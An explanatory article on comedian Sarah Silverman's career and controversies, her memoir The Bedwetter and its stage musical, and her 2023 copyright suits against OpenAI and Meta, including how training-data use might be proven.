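# Sarah Silverman: her comedy career, The Bedwetter, and the lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta

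## Who is Sarah Silverman, and how did her comedy career develop?

Sarah Silverman, born in 1970, is an American stand-up comedian, actress and writer who became known for telling appalling jokes in the voice of a cheerful woman too ignorant to see what is wrong with them. In July 2023, she and two other authors sued OpenAI and Meta, alleging that both companies had copied their books, including her 2010 memoir *The Bedwetter*, to train large language models. These programs learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce new text. Because of the suits, her name often comes up in debates about what AI companies may copy.

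Silverman grew up in New Hampshire and first tried stand-up at 17, in Boston, where she thought she was awful. She then studied drama at New York University for a year. In *Her parents died 9 days apart*, a 2025 Fresh Air interview on American public radio, she described going to classes all day, handing out flyers for a comedy club from four in the afternoon until two in the morning, and then being unable to stay awake in her eight o'clock class. She took a year off. When she was about to go back, her father offered to pay her rent and utilities for the three years that remained of her degree if she dropped out. Her rent was $350, so the deal saved him a lot of money. She accepted and performed in Greenwich Village clubs, and by the time she would have graduated, she had a job in television.

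### A season at Saturday Night Live

*Saturday Night Live*, NBC's late-night sketch show, hired Silverman for the 1993–94 season as a writer and featured player, the junior rank of the cast. She was 22 and worked there for eighteen weeks. One sketch she wrote alone reached dress rehearsal, according to Uproxx's *The Story Behind Sarah Silverman’s Firing From ‘Saturday Night Live’*, but none aired. She has said that a few sketches she co-wrote did air, but none that anyone would remember. On screen she mostly played small parts in other people's sketches. The show then dismissed her by fax.

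She did better in the rewriting sessions, which ran from noon on Thursday until about seven the next morning. The actor Michael McKean remembered that by three o'clock everyone else at the table was gloomy, while Silverman was bouncing around them like Tigger. Sketch shows need performers who can disappear into their roles, and Bob Odenkirk, a writer on the show who later cast her in his own sketch series, *Mr. Show*, thought Silverman was a poor fit. "She can play a character but she doesn't disappear into the character," he told *The New Yorker*.

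Silverman's own explanation was that she wasn't ready. She told Fresh Air in 2005 that she had known this when she took the job, but "what am I going to do, say no?" TribLive quotes her as saying that she wrote "not a single funny sketch", and she told Publishers Weekly in 2010 that when she reread the old scripts for her memoir, she found them "pretty terrible". The dismissal still shocked her, and for about a year she expected every new employer to fire her too. She later compared the experience to a broken bone, and said that once it had healed, nothing could faze her.

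Silverman acted in a third account, "The New Writer", a 1996 episode of *The Larry Sanders Show*, HBO's satire of a late-night talk show. She played a newly hired writer whose jokes never get on because the head writer prefers those of his male friends. In interviews she was slower to blame the men. She said in 2005 that being a woman in comedy had been fine for her. By 2025 she was recalling that older male comics had warned her off "women stuff" because they thought women in the audience were there on dates and laughed only when the man did. She said she had believed them because they were grown-ups.

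In the years after her dismissal, Silverman played a series of small parts. The Jewish Women's Archive's *Sarah Silverman* lists roles in *Seinfeld*, *There's Something About Mary* and *School of Rock*, and the voice of Hadassah Guberman, a prank-calling puppet on *Crank Yankers*. Silverman made her network stand-up debut on David Letterman's show in July 1997.

### "I'm always the idiot"

At some point in those years, Silverman settled on the character that made her famous, who shares her name, voice and way of standing. She said in 2005 that she talked and moved on stage completely as herself, but inside she was playing someone "more ignorant and arrogant". The character sweetly endorses a prejudice, believing she is being reasonable or even kind, and the audience is supposed to laugh at her for holding it. "I'm always the idiot," she explained in Fresh Air's *Sarah Silverman* (2010), and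 she thought this made the act safer than it seemed to people who called it edgy. *Sarah Silverman says ‘liberal douchiness’ lets her get away with offensive humour* (Brodsky, 2020) reports that she always said the opposite of what she thought and hoped the truth came through.

One routine from *Jesus Is Magic*, the 2005 concert film of her stage show, is a good example of Silverman's comedy. She says she doesn't want people to label her straight or gay. She wants them to look at her and see that she is white. She adds that she can say this because she used to go out with a man who was half black. Then she scolds herself for being a pessimist and says he's half white. She presents the correction as optimism, and it is funny only to a listener who notices that it treats being white as better than being black.

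She goes on to say that he left her because he had low self-esteem. She had complimented him by saying he would have made "a really expensive slave" (in the olden days, not now), and he somehow heard an insult. She says she can't control what he hears, and that he has to learn to love himself before she can stop hating his people. She adds that she doesn't mind if the audience thinks she is racist, as long as it thinks she is thin.

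Nearly every line is a liberal disclaimer or a piece of self-help advice, aimed at the wrong person. Silverman leaves the listener to work out that a high price for a slave is no compliment, that the man's self-esteem is fine, and that the woman telling the joke is the one with the problem. The act therefore depends heavily on who is listening. Silverman knew this, and used an old boyfriend's phrase, "mouthful-of-blood laughs", for the nights when people enjoyed the slur and missed the irony, which she said didn't happen often. Odenkirk's remark about *Saturday Night Live* is also relevant, because disappearing into a costume would signal to the audience that the performer is playing a character, and Silverman plays the bigot under her own name.

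Critics disagreed over whether the listener deserved that much trust. A 2005 essay in *Slate*, quoted in the Center for Artistic Activism's *Sarah Silverman, Comedy, and the idea of the meta-bigot*, put her among the "meta-bigots", comedians who parody the way people discuss race instead of discussing it. The essay warned that the result could look like ordinary bigotry to anyone distracted or conscious of history. The media scholar Henry Jenkins was more sympathetic. In *Awkward Conversations About Uncomfortable Laughter* (2007), he drew on the anthropologist Mary Douglas to argue that a clown's job is to show where the border lies between what people can and cannot say, which is why a good routine gets gasps as well as laughs.

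A. O. Scott made the more damaging criticism in his *New York Times* review of the film. He wrote that mocking political correctness had become its own form of political correctness, because the act flatters an audience already sure that it isn't racist. Silverman said the review felt like a kick in the stomach and that she found it fascinating. She later came to hold a similar view.

### The 2001 slur

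The method had already failed in public four years before the film, when Silverman told a joke about jury duty on NBC's *Late Night with Conan O'Brien* on 11 July 2001. In the joke, she wants to get out of serving, and a friend suggests writing something really racist on the form, such as that she hates Chinese people, using a slur for them. She doesn't want anyone to think she's racist, so she writes that she loves them, using the same slur.

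Guy Aoki, president of the watchdog group Media Action Network for Asian Americans, objected that there was no excuse for broadcasting the word. Playing it for laughs "just gives people permission to continue to use it", he said in Chortle's *Comic in race fury* (2001). He also thought Silverman had picked a group she could insult without consequences. Silverman did not apologise, but NBC called the broadcast a mistake. The Daily Herald's *Conan O’Brien takes the blame for slur* (2001) reported that O'Brien took the blame and apologised, saying he should have cut the sound.

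She and Aoki argued that August on Bill Maher's talk show *Politically Incorrect*. John Tateishi, a former director of a Japanese American civil-rights organisation, recalled warning Aoki beforehand that the two comedians would chew him up. He also recalled that the studio audience started on Silverman's side and finished on Aoki's (*It's That Guy*, Tateishi, 2014). Tateishi clearly supported Aoki, so his account of the audience's reaction should be treated with some caution.

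Silverman argued that the joke is about racism and that its speaker is the ignorant one. She seems to be right about whom it mocks. As the Las Vegas Sun explained, the character is so clueless that she thinks "love" makes the remark acceptable and doesn't notice the slur. But Aoki objected to the word being broadcast on national television in a form people could enjoy, and that objection doesn't depend on misreading the joke, because a viewer can follow the irony and still pick up the word.

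Her reasons for choosing the word don't help her much, either. She told Fresh Air that she needed the most racist word she could say on television, and that the alternative offered, "Jew", would have made the joke self-deprecating. She told *The New Yorker*, in a remark that CBS News reproduces, that she chose it over the permitted slurs because it was "a funnier-sounding word". The critic quoting her admired her ear for consonants but wondered what was left to subvert for someone who has been called the word.

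Silverman eventually dropped the joke, but she said this was only because she had repeated it so often in the argument that it had gone stale. Years later she was still not sorry. The Forward's *Sarah Silverman Says She Won’t Apologize Just Because You’re Offended* describes an interview in which she said, "None of my jokes were from a racist place."

### The Sarah Silverman Program and "Face Wars"

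The character got her own sitcom on 1 February 2007, when *The Sarah Silverman Program* premiered on the cable channel Comedy Central to 1.81 million viewers. Silverman created it with the writers Dan Harmon and Rob Schrab. She plays an idle, self-absorbed Sarah Silverman who gets into trouble in an idealised Los Angeles neighbourhood with her friends, played by Brian Posehn, Steve Agee and Jay Johnston, and her sister, played by Silverman's real sister Laura. The New York Sun's *See Sarah Swear* describes a scene in which Sarah tells a 70-year-old black woman how young she looks, then takes back the compliment when the delighted woman moves to kiss her.

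A sitcom suited Silverman's persona in one way, because other characters could now answer her. According to My Jewish Learning, her stand-up too often slid from edgy towards racist, while the series softened her by keeping the stereotypes but dropping the intent to insult.

That judgement predates "Face Wars", the third episode of the second season, which Comedy Central showed on 17 October 2007. Sarah tries to play at a private tennis club, but the receptionist turns her away because she isn't a member. Over breakfast, she tells her friends that she has suffered a hate crime. Asked whether the receptionist really said "Get out, Jew", Sarah says she did, "with her eyes." She claims that nothing is harder than being Jewish. A black waiter disagrees, and to settle the matter she goes about in blackface, says she is as beautiful as Queen Latifah and tells the congregation of an African-American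 church that she is black today. In one scene, young people in the same make-up demonstrate in the street.

The episode's plot follows her rule exactly, since Sarah is the idiot from the first minute. Quillette's *I Watched the Infamous Sarah Silverman Blackface Sitcom Episode. It Was Hilarious* (2026) defends the episode on those grounds and argues that it also mocks self-satisfied white progressives. Hardly anyone seems to have objected at the time. "I was praised for it! It made me famous!" Silverman told *GQ*, as reported in Chortle's *'I'm horrified by my blackface sketch'* (2018). She also said she had thought she could do it because she knew it was wrong and was clearly liberal.

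The objection is that blackface does harm no matter who the joke targets. Jewish Currents' *The Politics of "Jewface"* notes how common it was in comedies of the 2000s, long after people generally agreed that it was offensive, and cites the writer Saeed Jones on how particularly brutal a hurtful remark is when it comes from someone who has just made you laugh. The image also circulated without the context of the episode's plot. For years, strangers replied to anything Silverman posted about race with a still from the show and the words "this you?"

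Her own view moved a long way, in stages:

- In 2015, according to spiked's *Sarah Silverman* (2019), she called it her most regrettable joke and said the stills looked "totally racist out of context".
- In 2018 she said she no longer stood by the sketch. She had thought she was "dealing with racism by using racism", and put that down to living in a liberal bubble.
- In August 2019 she disclosed that a film's producers had seen the picture and fired her at eleven o'clock the night before she was due to start. She didn't fight it, CNN (2019) reported, though in the same conversation she attacked the public appetite for such punishments as "righteousness porn".
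- In 2022 she told her podcast listeners that "there is absolutely no context that makes blackface okay".
- In 2025 she said that her intentions had been good and also ignorant, in an interview summarised by TheWrap's *Sarah Silverman Says She Regrets ‘F–king Ignorant’ Blackface Episode*.

The most important change in how Silverman defended her comedy came between 2015 and 2022. She relied entirely on context in 2001 and still mostly did in 2015, but by 2022 she had given up that defence, at least for blackface. Fresh Air (2022) also reported a broader doubt about whether, when she mocked racism, she had understood how limited her view was as a white person. She had partly acknowledged this in 2005, when she said "I have no license to be doing what I'm doing" while defending the act.

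Some critics thought her regret came too easily. The Independent pointed out that the sketch had helped to launch her career, and that remorse could not change that. She seems to accept this, but will not apologise on demand. Chortle's *Sarah Silverman* (2025) puts her position as "Only apologise when you're sorry." She told her listeners that every streaming service had deleted the episode, and Jacques Berlinerblau repeated the claim in *Can We Laugh At That?*, but a Quillette writer found it on Apple TV in Canada in May 2026.

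The series nearly ended after two seasons. Comedy Central wanted to make the third for less money, and in March 2009 Silverman threatened to quit. The stand-off lasted four days, according to Chortle. Logo, a sister channel for gay and lesbian viewers, then agreed to cover part of the cost in return for the right to show the series, which suited the channel because Posehn and Agee play a couple. Silverman earned an Emmy nomination that year as lead actress in a comedy and wore a false moustache to the ceremony. The third and last season ran in 2010. Salon's *Sarah Silverman fired from new movie over 2007 blackface sketch* (2019) gives the total as 32 episodes. Silverman has since said that she loves the show and that a great deal in it is "problematic".

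### After the persona

Much of her later audience doesn't know the character from her earlier comedy. Children know her as the voice of Vanellope von Schweetz, a misfit in a racing game, in Disney's *Wreck-It Ralph* (2012) and its 2018 sequel. She is also a regular voice on the animated series *Bob's Burgers*. She played a dramatic lead in *I Smile Back* (2015), as a suburban mother with depression and an addiction, and received a Screen Actors Guild nomination for the role. From 2017 to late 2018 she hosted *I Love You, America*, a Hulu talk show in which she talked with people she disagreed with and tried to understand them. She began a podcast in October 2020, and a musical based on her memoir opened off Broadway in 2022.

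The change in her stand-up was gradual. The Forward saw the first sign of it in *We Are Miracles*, her 2013 HBO special. At 42 she was still joking about rape and the Holocaust, but now she would stop, back up and explain herself, which her old character could never have done. The special won her a second Emmy, for writing; her first, in 2008, was for a comic song she performed with Matt Damon. She then released *A Speck of Dust* (Netflix, 2017) and *Someone You Love* (2023), which fulfilled her contract with HBO and won a Writers Guild award. Salon (2023) found *Someone You Love* earnest and noted that she deliberately avoided provoking anyone.

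*PostMortem*, her fifth special, came out on Netflix on 20 May 2025. It is about the deaths of her father and stepmother, nine days apart, in May 2023. She tells the audience that they gave her so much, "and, most recently, about an hour of new material". The best of it comes from a recording of the appointment at which a doctor told her stepmother that she had cancer. Her father first said "I'm alone", then "I'm a widow". When he sobbed afterwards that he didn't want to be in a world without his wife, Silverman tried to console him by pointing out that, statistically, he wouldn't be.

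Reviewers disagreed about whether the special worked. The Arts Desk's *Sarah Silverman, Netflix Special review* called it an affectionate memorial, very different from her old shock tactics. Rowles (2025), in *Not To Be Mean to Sarah Silverman, But*, thought it fell between a comedy special and a meditation on grief, and preferred the podcast episode where she had first told many of the same stories. Silverman called it the truest special she had made, and her family, who are normally skeptical of what she says on stage, told her that everything in it had happened.

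## What is The Bedwetter, and how did it become a musical?

HarperCollins published Silverman's memoir, *The Bedwetter: Stories of Courage, Redemption, and Pee*, on 20 April 2010, five days after the last episode of *The Sarah Silverman Program*. The title refers to her bed-wetting, which continued until she was about 16. The book includes stories about that and her childhood depression, as well as chapters on stand-up, television and being Jewish in New Hampshire. In the foreword, she says she doesn't want to share wisdom or inspire anyone, and is writing because "I am a famous comedian, which is how it works now."

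Silverman found writing the book hard at first. In Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Sarah Silverman* (2010), she said that stand-ups learn to boil a story down to its core, and that she had to unlearn this. She also began by imitating how she thought writers wrote, and made progress only after throwing those pages away.

The finished book parodies the conventions of books. Silverman wrote her own foreword, which includes emails from her editor, David Hirshey, worrying about that choice. In a "Midword" halfway through, the two argue over whether the subtitle should say "pee" or "pee-pee". The chapter lengths are also a joke. According to the table of contents in Barnes & Noble's *The Bedwetter*, "The Most Important Thing in Life: Being on TV" runs to forty pages, and "The Second-Most-Important Thing in Life: Love" runs to four. God writes the afterword in 2063 to mark Silverman's death at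 93, and mentions that he is "really proud of cancer".

### Turning shame into jokes

Silverman's parents sent her to sleepaway camp from the age of six. In a passage that J. Weekly quotes, she recalls, "I was coated in hair, and I smelled like pee." She adds that most things in life depend on context. If her parents had sent her to live with the baboons at the Bronx Zoo instead, she would have spent her time "judging the others for flinging poo and feeling downright aristocratic."

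The girl is as hairy and smelly among the baboons as she is at camp, but Silverman has put her beside animals that are worse. This narrator is the one who smells, and unlike the character in Silverman's stand-up, she understands everything.

She also jokes about her depression, though not about how it began. It came when she was 13, "as fast as a cloud covering the sun", and lasted three years. Her first psychiatrist told her to take Xanax, a sedative, whenever she felt sad. She was in the waiting room for her second appointment when another doctor ran in screaming that the psychiatrist had hanged himself. The Week's *Growing up Sarah Silverman* quotes her joking complaint that there should be "some protocol, some set of standards" for giving depressed teenage girls this kind of news. A later doctor raised the dose until she was taking 16 Xanax a day, and she missed months of high school.

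Silverman told both her first successful joke and her first failed one to her grandmother. At three, when Nana offered her brownies, Silverman told her where to shove them and got a laugh. The failed joke, at five, was about her brother Jeffrey, who had died before she was born. He suffocated in his crib as a baby while staying with his grandparents. When Nana told the girls in the car to put their seat belts on, Silverman joked that they should, because they didn't want to end up like Jeffrey. Nana, who had found his body, burst into sobs. Silverman told Fresh Air in 2010 that this taught her that comedy has consequences, and that she thinks of it when she writes her riskier material.

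Silverman said in the same interview that after years of wetting the bed at camp, she wasn't afraid of bombing on stage.

The chapters on her career are lighter. She recalls the New York clubs and the day at *Saturday Night Live* when she tried to spear a pencil through Al Franken's hair but stabbed him in the head instead. She also describes her fights with network censors and answers people who objected to her jokes about Britney Spears and Paris Hilton. She says her editor nagged her into writing the chapter called "Jew". She calls her stage persona "a funny way of being sincere."

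### Sales and reviews

The memoir entered the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list at number nine and climbed to seven the following week, according to LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers May 16, 2010* (2010). Books by two other comedians, Carol Burnett and Chelsea Handler, ranked above it at two and three. It then fell to twelve, and was at sixteen on LibraryAware's list for 30 May.

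Most reviewers liked the book, and several were surprised by what they liked. Josh Sandoval, in the Los Angeles Times' *Book review*, had expected the shock humour but was struck by the honesty, though a section about diaries bored him. The A.V. Club found the book "short on laughs" for a comedian's memoir but "surprisingly moving", and thought it weakest where Silverman answers her critics. Will Leitch of *New York* magazine, quoted in The Week, called it "odd, shambling, and funny" and could tell that she had written it without a plan. The magazine also found it "curiously unreflective", according to EarlyWord's *Silverman’s Media Shower*. That seems fair, because Silverman often makes a joke just when a reader might want to know what she thought about the events she describes.

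The harshest review was Robshaw (2011), *The Bedwetter*, a short piece in Britain's *The Independent*. Robshaw found the book "laboured and over-extended" and suspected that the stories would be funnier on stage. Publishers Weekly's *The Bedwetter* (2010), a review of the audiobook, which Silverman reads herself, offers some support for this. The reviewer thought that her timing improved the text and that her little-girl voice made the serious parts unexpectedly poignant.

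### From a life to a single year

The songwriter Adam Schlesinger had the idea of putting the book on stage. He had co-founded the rock band Fountains of Wayne and written songs for the television series *Crazy Ex-Girlfriend*. In about 2013 he came to Silverman's house, told her that her memoir was a musical and went through it with her. He said the first chapter, "Cursed from the Start", was a song, and it was the opening number for years before they cut it.

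Silverman described the drafts in *Sarah Silverman's Musical Theatre Debut Will Have to Wait* (Weinert-Kendt, 2020), an interview recorded in February 2020. In the first draft, a ten-year-old told her life story as a stand-up act, and the plot continued through her move to New York and her first attempts at comedy. Then the playwright Joshua Harmon, who wrote *Bad Jews*, joined the project, and the story shrank to one year. Sarah is ten, her parents have just divorced, and she is the new girl at a school in Bedford, New Hampshire, where nobody has met a Jew. The writers moved a disastrous sleepover at age seven and her depression at 13 into that year.

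The show drops nearly all of the memoir's second half, including *Saturday Night Live* and the sitcom. It keeps the family, the Xanax and the dead psychiatrist's name, Dr. Riley. It also makes a character of Miss New Hampshire, based on an evening when Silverman was about ten. She and her mother were watching Johnny Carson's talk show when an actress who had once held that title casually mentioned that she used to wet the bed. Silverman had assumed that bedwetting would be her darkest secret for life.

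The father, Donald, runs a discount clothing shop, and in the song "In My Line of Work" he explains to his daughter's new friends how he knows all their mothers. Silverman told Fresh Air that this was exaggerated but not invented. Her real father saw the show five times in one weekend. Darren Goldstein, who played Donald, recalled in WTOP's *Comedian Sarah Silverman turns autobiography into new musical at DC’s Arena Stage* that Silverman's father later texted him to say that the scene in which a doctor prescribes the Xanax was exactly how it had happened.

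Silverman's mother, Beth Ann, fared worse when the story was compressed into one year. In the musical she is too depressed to leave her bed, which was true at the time. But two years later the real Beth Ann founded a theatre company, and she directed fifty plays over the next 25 years. Silverman said she was frustrated that the one-year plot had no room for this.

The credits for the finished work are:

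- book (the script) by Joshua Harmon and Sarah Silverman
- music by Adam Schlesinger
- lyrics by Adam Schlesinger and Sarah Silverman
- direction by Anne Kauffman

Under copyright law, the musical is a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one. Silverman, who wrote the memoir, also helped write the musical.

### After Schlesinger's death

The Atlantic Theater Company, an off-Broadway theatre in New York, planned to begin previews on 25 April 2020. The pandemic closed the city's theatres in March, and Schlesinger, the show's composer, died of COVID-19 on 1 April, aged 52. The show was ready for rehearsal by then, but writers of musicals expect to keep cutting and adding songs until opening night, so it still needed a composer.

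The Atlantic kept the team together with weekly video meetings and brought in David Yazbek, who wrote the score of *The Band's Visit*. "We had to find someone, not to replace Adam but to fill the void", Silverman told American Theatre. Accounts of how much Yazbek wrote vary slightly. Fresh Air's host said he had completed the songs, but Silverman said most of them were Schlesinger's and compared Yazbek to a doula, who helps at someone else's birth. A 2022 review excerpted by Theatre In New York mentions changes to music, lyrics and song order. The Atlantic billed him only as a creative consultant. By 2025 he was credited with additional music and lyrics, so his share had probably grown.

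Kauffman came to think the delay had helped, and said every show should have a two-year gap just before rehearsals. Silverman agreed, saying the musical would have been solid in 2020 but was "far more fully realized now".

### New York and Washington

*The Bedwetter* opened in New York on 7 June 2022, though the theatre magazine Playbill has published both that date and 23 May. The earlier date appears in *Sarah Silverman Musical The Bedwetter Completes World Premiere Run Off-Broadway July 10*. *Go Inside the Celebration of the Sarah Silverman Musical The Bedwetter* (Wiltbank and Culwell-Block, 2022) explains that 23 May was the planned opening, and that the company still held a party that day after moving the official opening to June. The reviews are also dated 7 June.

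| | Atlantic Theater Company, New York | Arena Stage, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Performances | 30 April to 10 July 2022 | 4 February to 16 March 2025 |
| Official opening | 7 June 2022 | 13 February 2025 |
| Length | Two acts, about two hours with an intermission | One act, about 100 minutes |
| Sarah | Zoe Glick | Aria Kane |
| Beth Ann, her mother | Caissie Levy (Jessica Vosk in the last week) | Shoshana Bean |
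| Donald, her father | Darren Goldstein | Darren Goldstein |
| Nana | Bebe Neuwirth (Elizabeth Ward Land in the last week) | Liz Larsen |
| Miss New Hampshire | Ashley Blanchet | Ashley Blanchet |
| Both doctors | Rick Crom | Rick Crom |
| Set design | Laura Jellinek | David Korins |
| Choreography | Byron Easley | Danny Mefford |

The Atlantic extended the run twice, but the reviews were mixed. Jesse Green of *The New York Times* disliked much of it. In an excerpt in BroadwayWorld's *Review Roundup* (2022), he writes that the show might have been better if Schlesinger had lived, and that a stronger staging could have hidden its faults. Instead he saw an awkward set, a "middle-school aesthetic" and numbers that went on too long, including one about Xanax. Robert Hofler, in TheWrap's *‘The Bedwetter’ Off Broadway Review*, enjoyed the nastiness but lost patience when the show turned sentimental.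 Tim Teeman of *The Daily Beast* had nearly the opposite complaint, that the show skirted the family's pain, especially Jeffrey's death, and ended with a shrug.

Alexis Soloski of *The Guardian*, the most persuasive of the musical's admirers, thought it took both the child's emotional life and the adults' lives as seriously as they deserved, and she didn't mind that the ending settles nothing. Frank Scheck of *New York Stage Review* called it one of the funniest and sweetest shows in town. The musical received four nominations in the 2023 awards season: a Drama Desk nomination for lyrics, a Lucille Lortel nomination for a featured performer, and Outer Critics Circle nominations for new off-Broadway musical and new score (Playbill, 2022).

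Arena Stage advertised a "new book" for the Washington production. That probably overstates the change, since Harmon and Silverman were still the credited writers and Goldstein spoke of "some nips and tucks". But he also said that the structure was new, particularly in the second half, and that losing the intermission kept the audience "on the ride". The show was twenty minutes shorter, but the old running time had included the intermission, so the writers cut less than twenty minutes of material. The new set and shorter running time dealt with two of Green's complaints. The production kept the Xanax number, with a chorus line of tap-dancing pills.

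Washington's critics were warmer. In DC Theater Arts' *Sarah Silverman’s hilarious and poignant ‘The Bedwetter’ opens at Arena Stage*, Amy Kotkin praised almost everything except Kane's microphone, which made some of the swearing hard to hear. Loria (2025), in *The Bedwetter Soaks Up Laughs at Arena Stage*, also found the show hilarious, though he noted that the ending still didn't resolve much.

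In an extract in BroadwayWorld's *Review Roundup* (2025), Naveen Kumar of *The Washington Post* calls the show a "lovely chamber piece" but ranks it below *Fun Home* and *Kimberly Akimbo*, two other musicals about unusual girls in difficult families, because nearly every song is about Sarah. The *New York Post* had also said in 2022 that there was too much Sarah in it. The problem seems to come from how Harmon adapted the memoir. Showing a single year through one child's eyes gave a rambling book a plot, but it left the mother and grandmother, whose troubles are worse than Sarah's, with only a song or two each to explain themselves.

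The Washington production received one nomination for a Helen Hayes Award, the city's main theatre prize. Kane was nominated as lead performer in a musical but lost to Rob McClure and Douglas Sills, according to Theatre Washington's *Helen Hayes Awards* (2026). Arena had staged the show by arrangement with the Broadway producers Tom Kirdahy and Barry and Fran Weissler, which suggests that somebody hoped to stage it beyond Washington. As of December 2026, however, there seems to have been no further production and no announcement of a Broadway transfer.

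## How did the memoir become evidence against OpenAI and Meta?

To train a language model on a book, a company first needs a digital copy. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Given "I was coated in hair, and I smelled like", it might predict "smoke". Silverman wrote "pee", so the software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make "pee" slightly more likely next time. It repeats this for the rest of the book and an enormous amount of other text. The finished model consists of these weights and doesn't include the file of *The Bedwetter*.

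US copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work, distribute it and make derivative works from it. It protects an author's wording, but not the facts and ideas in a book. Anyone may report that Silverman wet the bed until she was about 16, but reprinting her chapter about it requires permission or a legal excuse such as fair use. The copy made at the start of training therefore matters whatever the model later does with it, because it contains every word of the book.

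### Two suits on one day

On 7 July 2023, Silverman and the novelists Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. They sued Meta there the same day over its Llama models. Their lawyers were Matthew Butterick and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, which had brought a similar case against OpenAI nine days earlier for the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad, according to Publishers Weekly (2024).

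The three authors are named plaintiffs in both cases, which are proposed class actions. This means they sue for themselves and also ask to represent other people in the same position. The *Complaint* (2023) against OpenAI defines the class as everyone in the United States who owns a US copyright in any work that OpenAI used as training data, and estimates that this includes at least thousands of people. Until a judge certifies a class, rulings bind only the named plaintiffs. Salon (2023) called Silverman "one of the three lead plaintiffs". Her name comes first in the OpenAI suit and Kadrey's in the Meta suit, but all three had the same legal role.

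The authors wanted damages, legal costs and court orders requiring the companies to change their models, including by having them show copyright information where appropriate. The lawyers put the demand at $1 billion on a cover sheet for the OpenAI suit. They did not specifically ask the court to order the models destroyed. In O'Brien (2023), *Sarah Silverman’s lawyer predicts her case will blow wide open*, an Associated Press report, Saveri said authors weren't necessarily asking companies to throw everything away and start over, but writers needed some form of compensation.

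### Silverman on consent and payment

Butterick recruited Silverman. In *AI Suit, Rats, Glimmers*, an episode of her Lemonada Media podcast recorded in autumn 2023, she recalled that he had been a year ahead of her in high school and had once accompanied her on the piano in a talent show. She described herself as one of a handful of authors in the case and said her fame could bring it attention.

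Silverman complained that writers had educated these systems "unwittingly and without consent", and she hoped for a precedent "so that people get paid when their work is used". By comparison, she said, if a fan in a small New Hampshire town posted a *Saturday Night Live* sketch online, NBCUniversal would have it taken down in less than a day. She had even had her own stand-up removed after posting it.

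"We're not saying don't use AI," Silverman added. She said the authors were not like Blockbuster, insisting that everyone keep watching VHS tapes. Beyond books, she worried that Disney already had enough recordings of her and John C. Reilly to make endless *Wreck-It Ralph* sequels without them. That worry was also about who gets paid, and she didn't discuss any danger AI might pose to the public.

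She was blunter as guest host of *The Daily Show* later that year. The Daily Beast's *Sarah Silverman Rips Into ChatGPT* quotes her as saying that AI companies use artists' work "without consent or credit or payment", and that ChatGPT had stolen "My jokes, my life, my experiences, my pain." Copyright protects the jokes as she wrote them, but not the facts of her life. She also told viewers flatly that *The Bedwetter* was one of 100,000 books used to train ChatGPT. Her lawyers had been just as firm that OpenAI copied the book, but they still had to prove it.

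### ChatGPT's summary of The Bedwetter

OpenAI had not disclosed which books it used, so the lawyers prompted ChatGPT to "Summarize in detail the first part" of *The Bedwetter*, then asked twice for the next part and once for the last. They attached the answers to the *Complaint*, along with a registration record showing that Silverman, not her publisher, claimed the copyright. The lawyers conceded that the summaries "get some details wrong" but called them "very accurate" and argued that producing them was "only possible if ChatGPT was trained on Plaintiffs' copyrighted works."

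ChatGPT correctly mentioned the bed-wetting, her father's clothing shop, her depression at 13, her departure from New York University and the dismissal by fax. But some of its mistakes count against the lawyers' inference. In its last answer, ChatGPT said that the memoir covers Silverman's relationship with the actor Michael Sheen, which began after the book came out, so that detail must have come from another source. It also said that she describes the "eventual cancellation" of her sitcom, which is unlikely because the book went on sale five days after the final episode. Its answers were also inconsistent about how long she took Xanax, giving a year in the first and "many years" in the last.

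ChatGPT's summary also left out the psychiatrist who hanged himself, the 16 pills a day, and Silverman's brother Jeffrey. It said the book ends "on a reflective note" about the role of comedy in society, but the book actually ends with God announcing Silverman's death. Someone who had read a biographical article and a few interviews could probably have written nearly all of the summary without opening the memoir.

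Within days, the Associated Press asked whether ChatGPT might have relied on customer reviews, online chatter or writing about the musical. Saveri told the agency that the other side had no "alternative explanation". *Summarization and ChatGPT* (Rosenthal-Larrea, Barabander and Dai-He, 2024), by three lawyers at the firm Cravath, later offered one. It distinguishes between asking for a summary of a pasted text, which the model can work from, and asking without supplying the text. Silverman's lawyers pasted in nothing, so unless ChatGPT looked something up, the information was somehow in its weights. But that doesn't identify the text it came from. About 85 per cent of the training data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, came from web pages and Wikipedia, which could easily have included detailed summaries by other people.

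The musical is the least likely of these sources, because it covers one year of Silverman's childhood, while most of ChatGPT's summary is about her career. Reviews, profiles and interviews are much more likely. By 2023, Silverman had been telling journalists the same stories for over a decade.

### What would count as proof?

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) examines statistical tests that try to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. Anyone relying on such a test has to show that a positive result would be unlikely if the model had never trained on the text. Similarly, to know how much ChatGPT's summary of *The Bedwetter* proves, one would have to put the same four questions to a second ChatGPT, trained on the same data without the book. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know exactly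 what is in the training data, and retraining a large model would be far too expensive.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. Two require an author to plant special data or hidden marks before training, so they don't help with a book published in 2010. The third is to make the model reproduce the text.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested how much of 200 books could be extracted from 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. If this was at least 0.1 per cent, they counted the passage as extracted. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance would get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts.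 Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, a later Meta model, had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost completely.

Failing to extract a book from a model doesn't show that the model never trained on it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes an attempt to get Llama to reproduce Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was known to be in its training data. Llama produced the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt, but the passage it wrote was not Kadrey's. A model can therefore learn who is in a book without retaining its sentences, so OpenAI's model could have trained on *The Bedwetter* and still produced a vague, partly wrong summary.

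The summaries fit both explanations. They made the accusation plausible, but the authors needed OpenAI's records or testimony to prove it, and a lawsuit could force the company to provide them.

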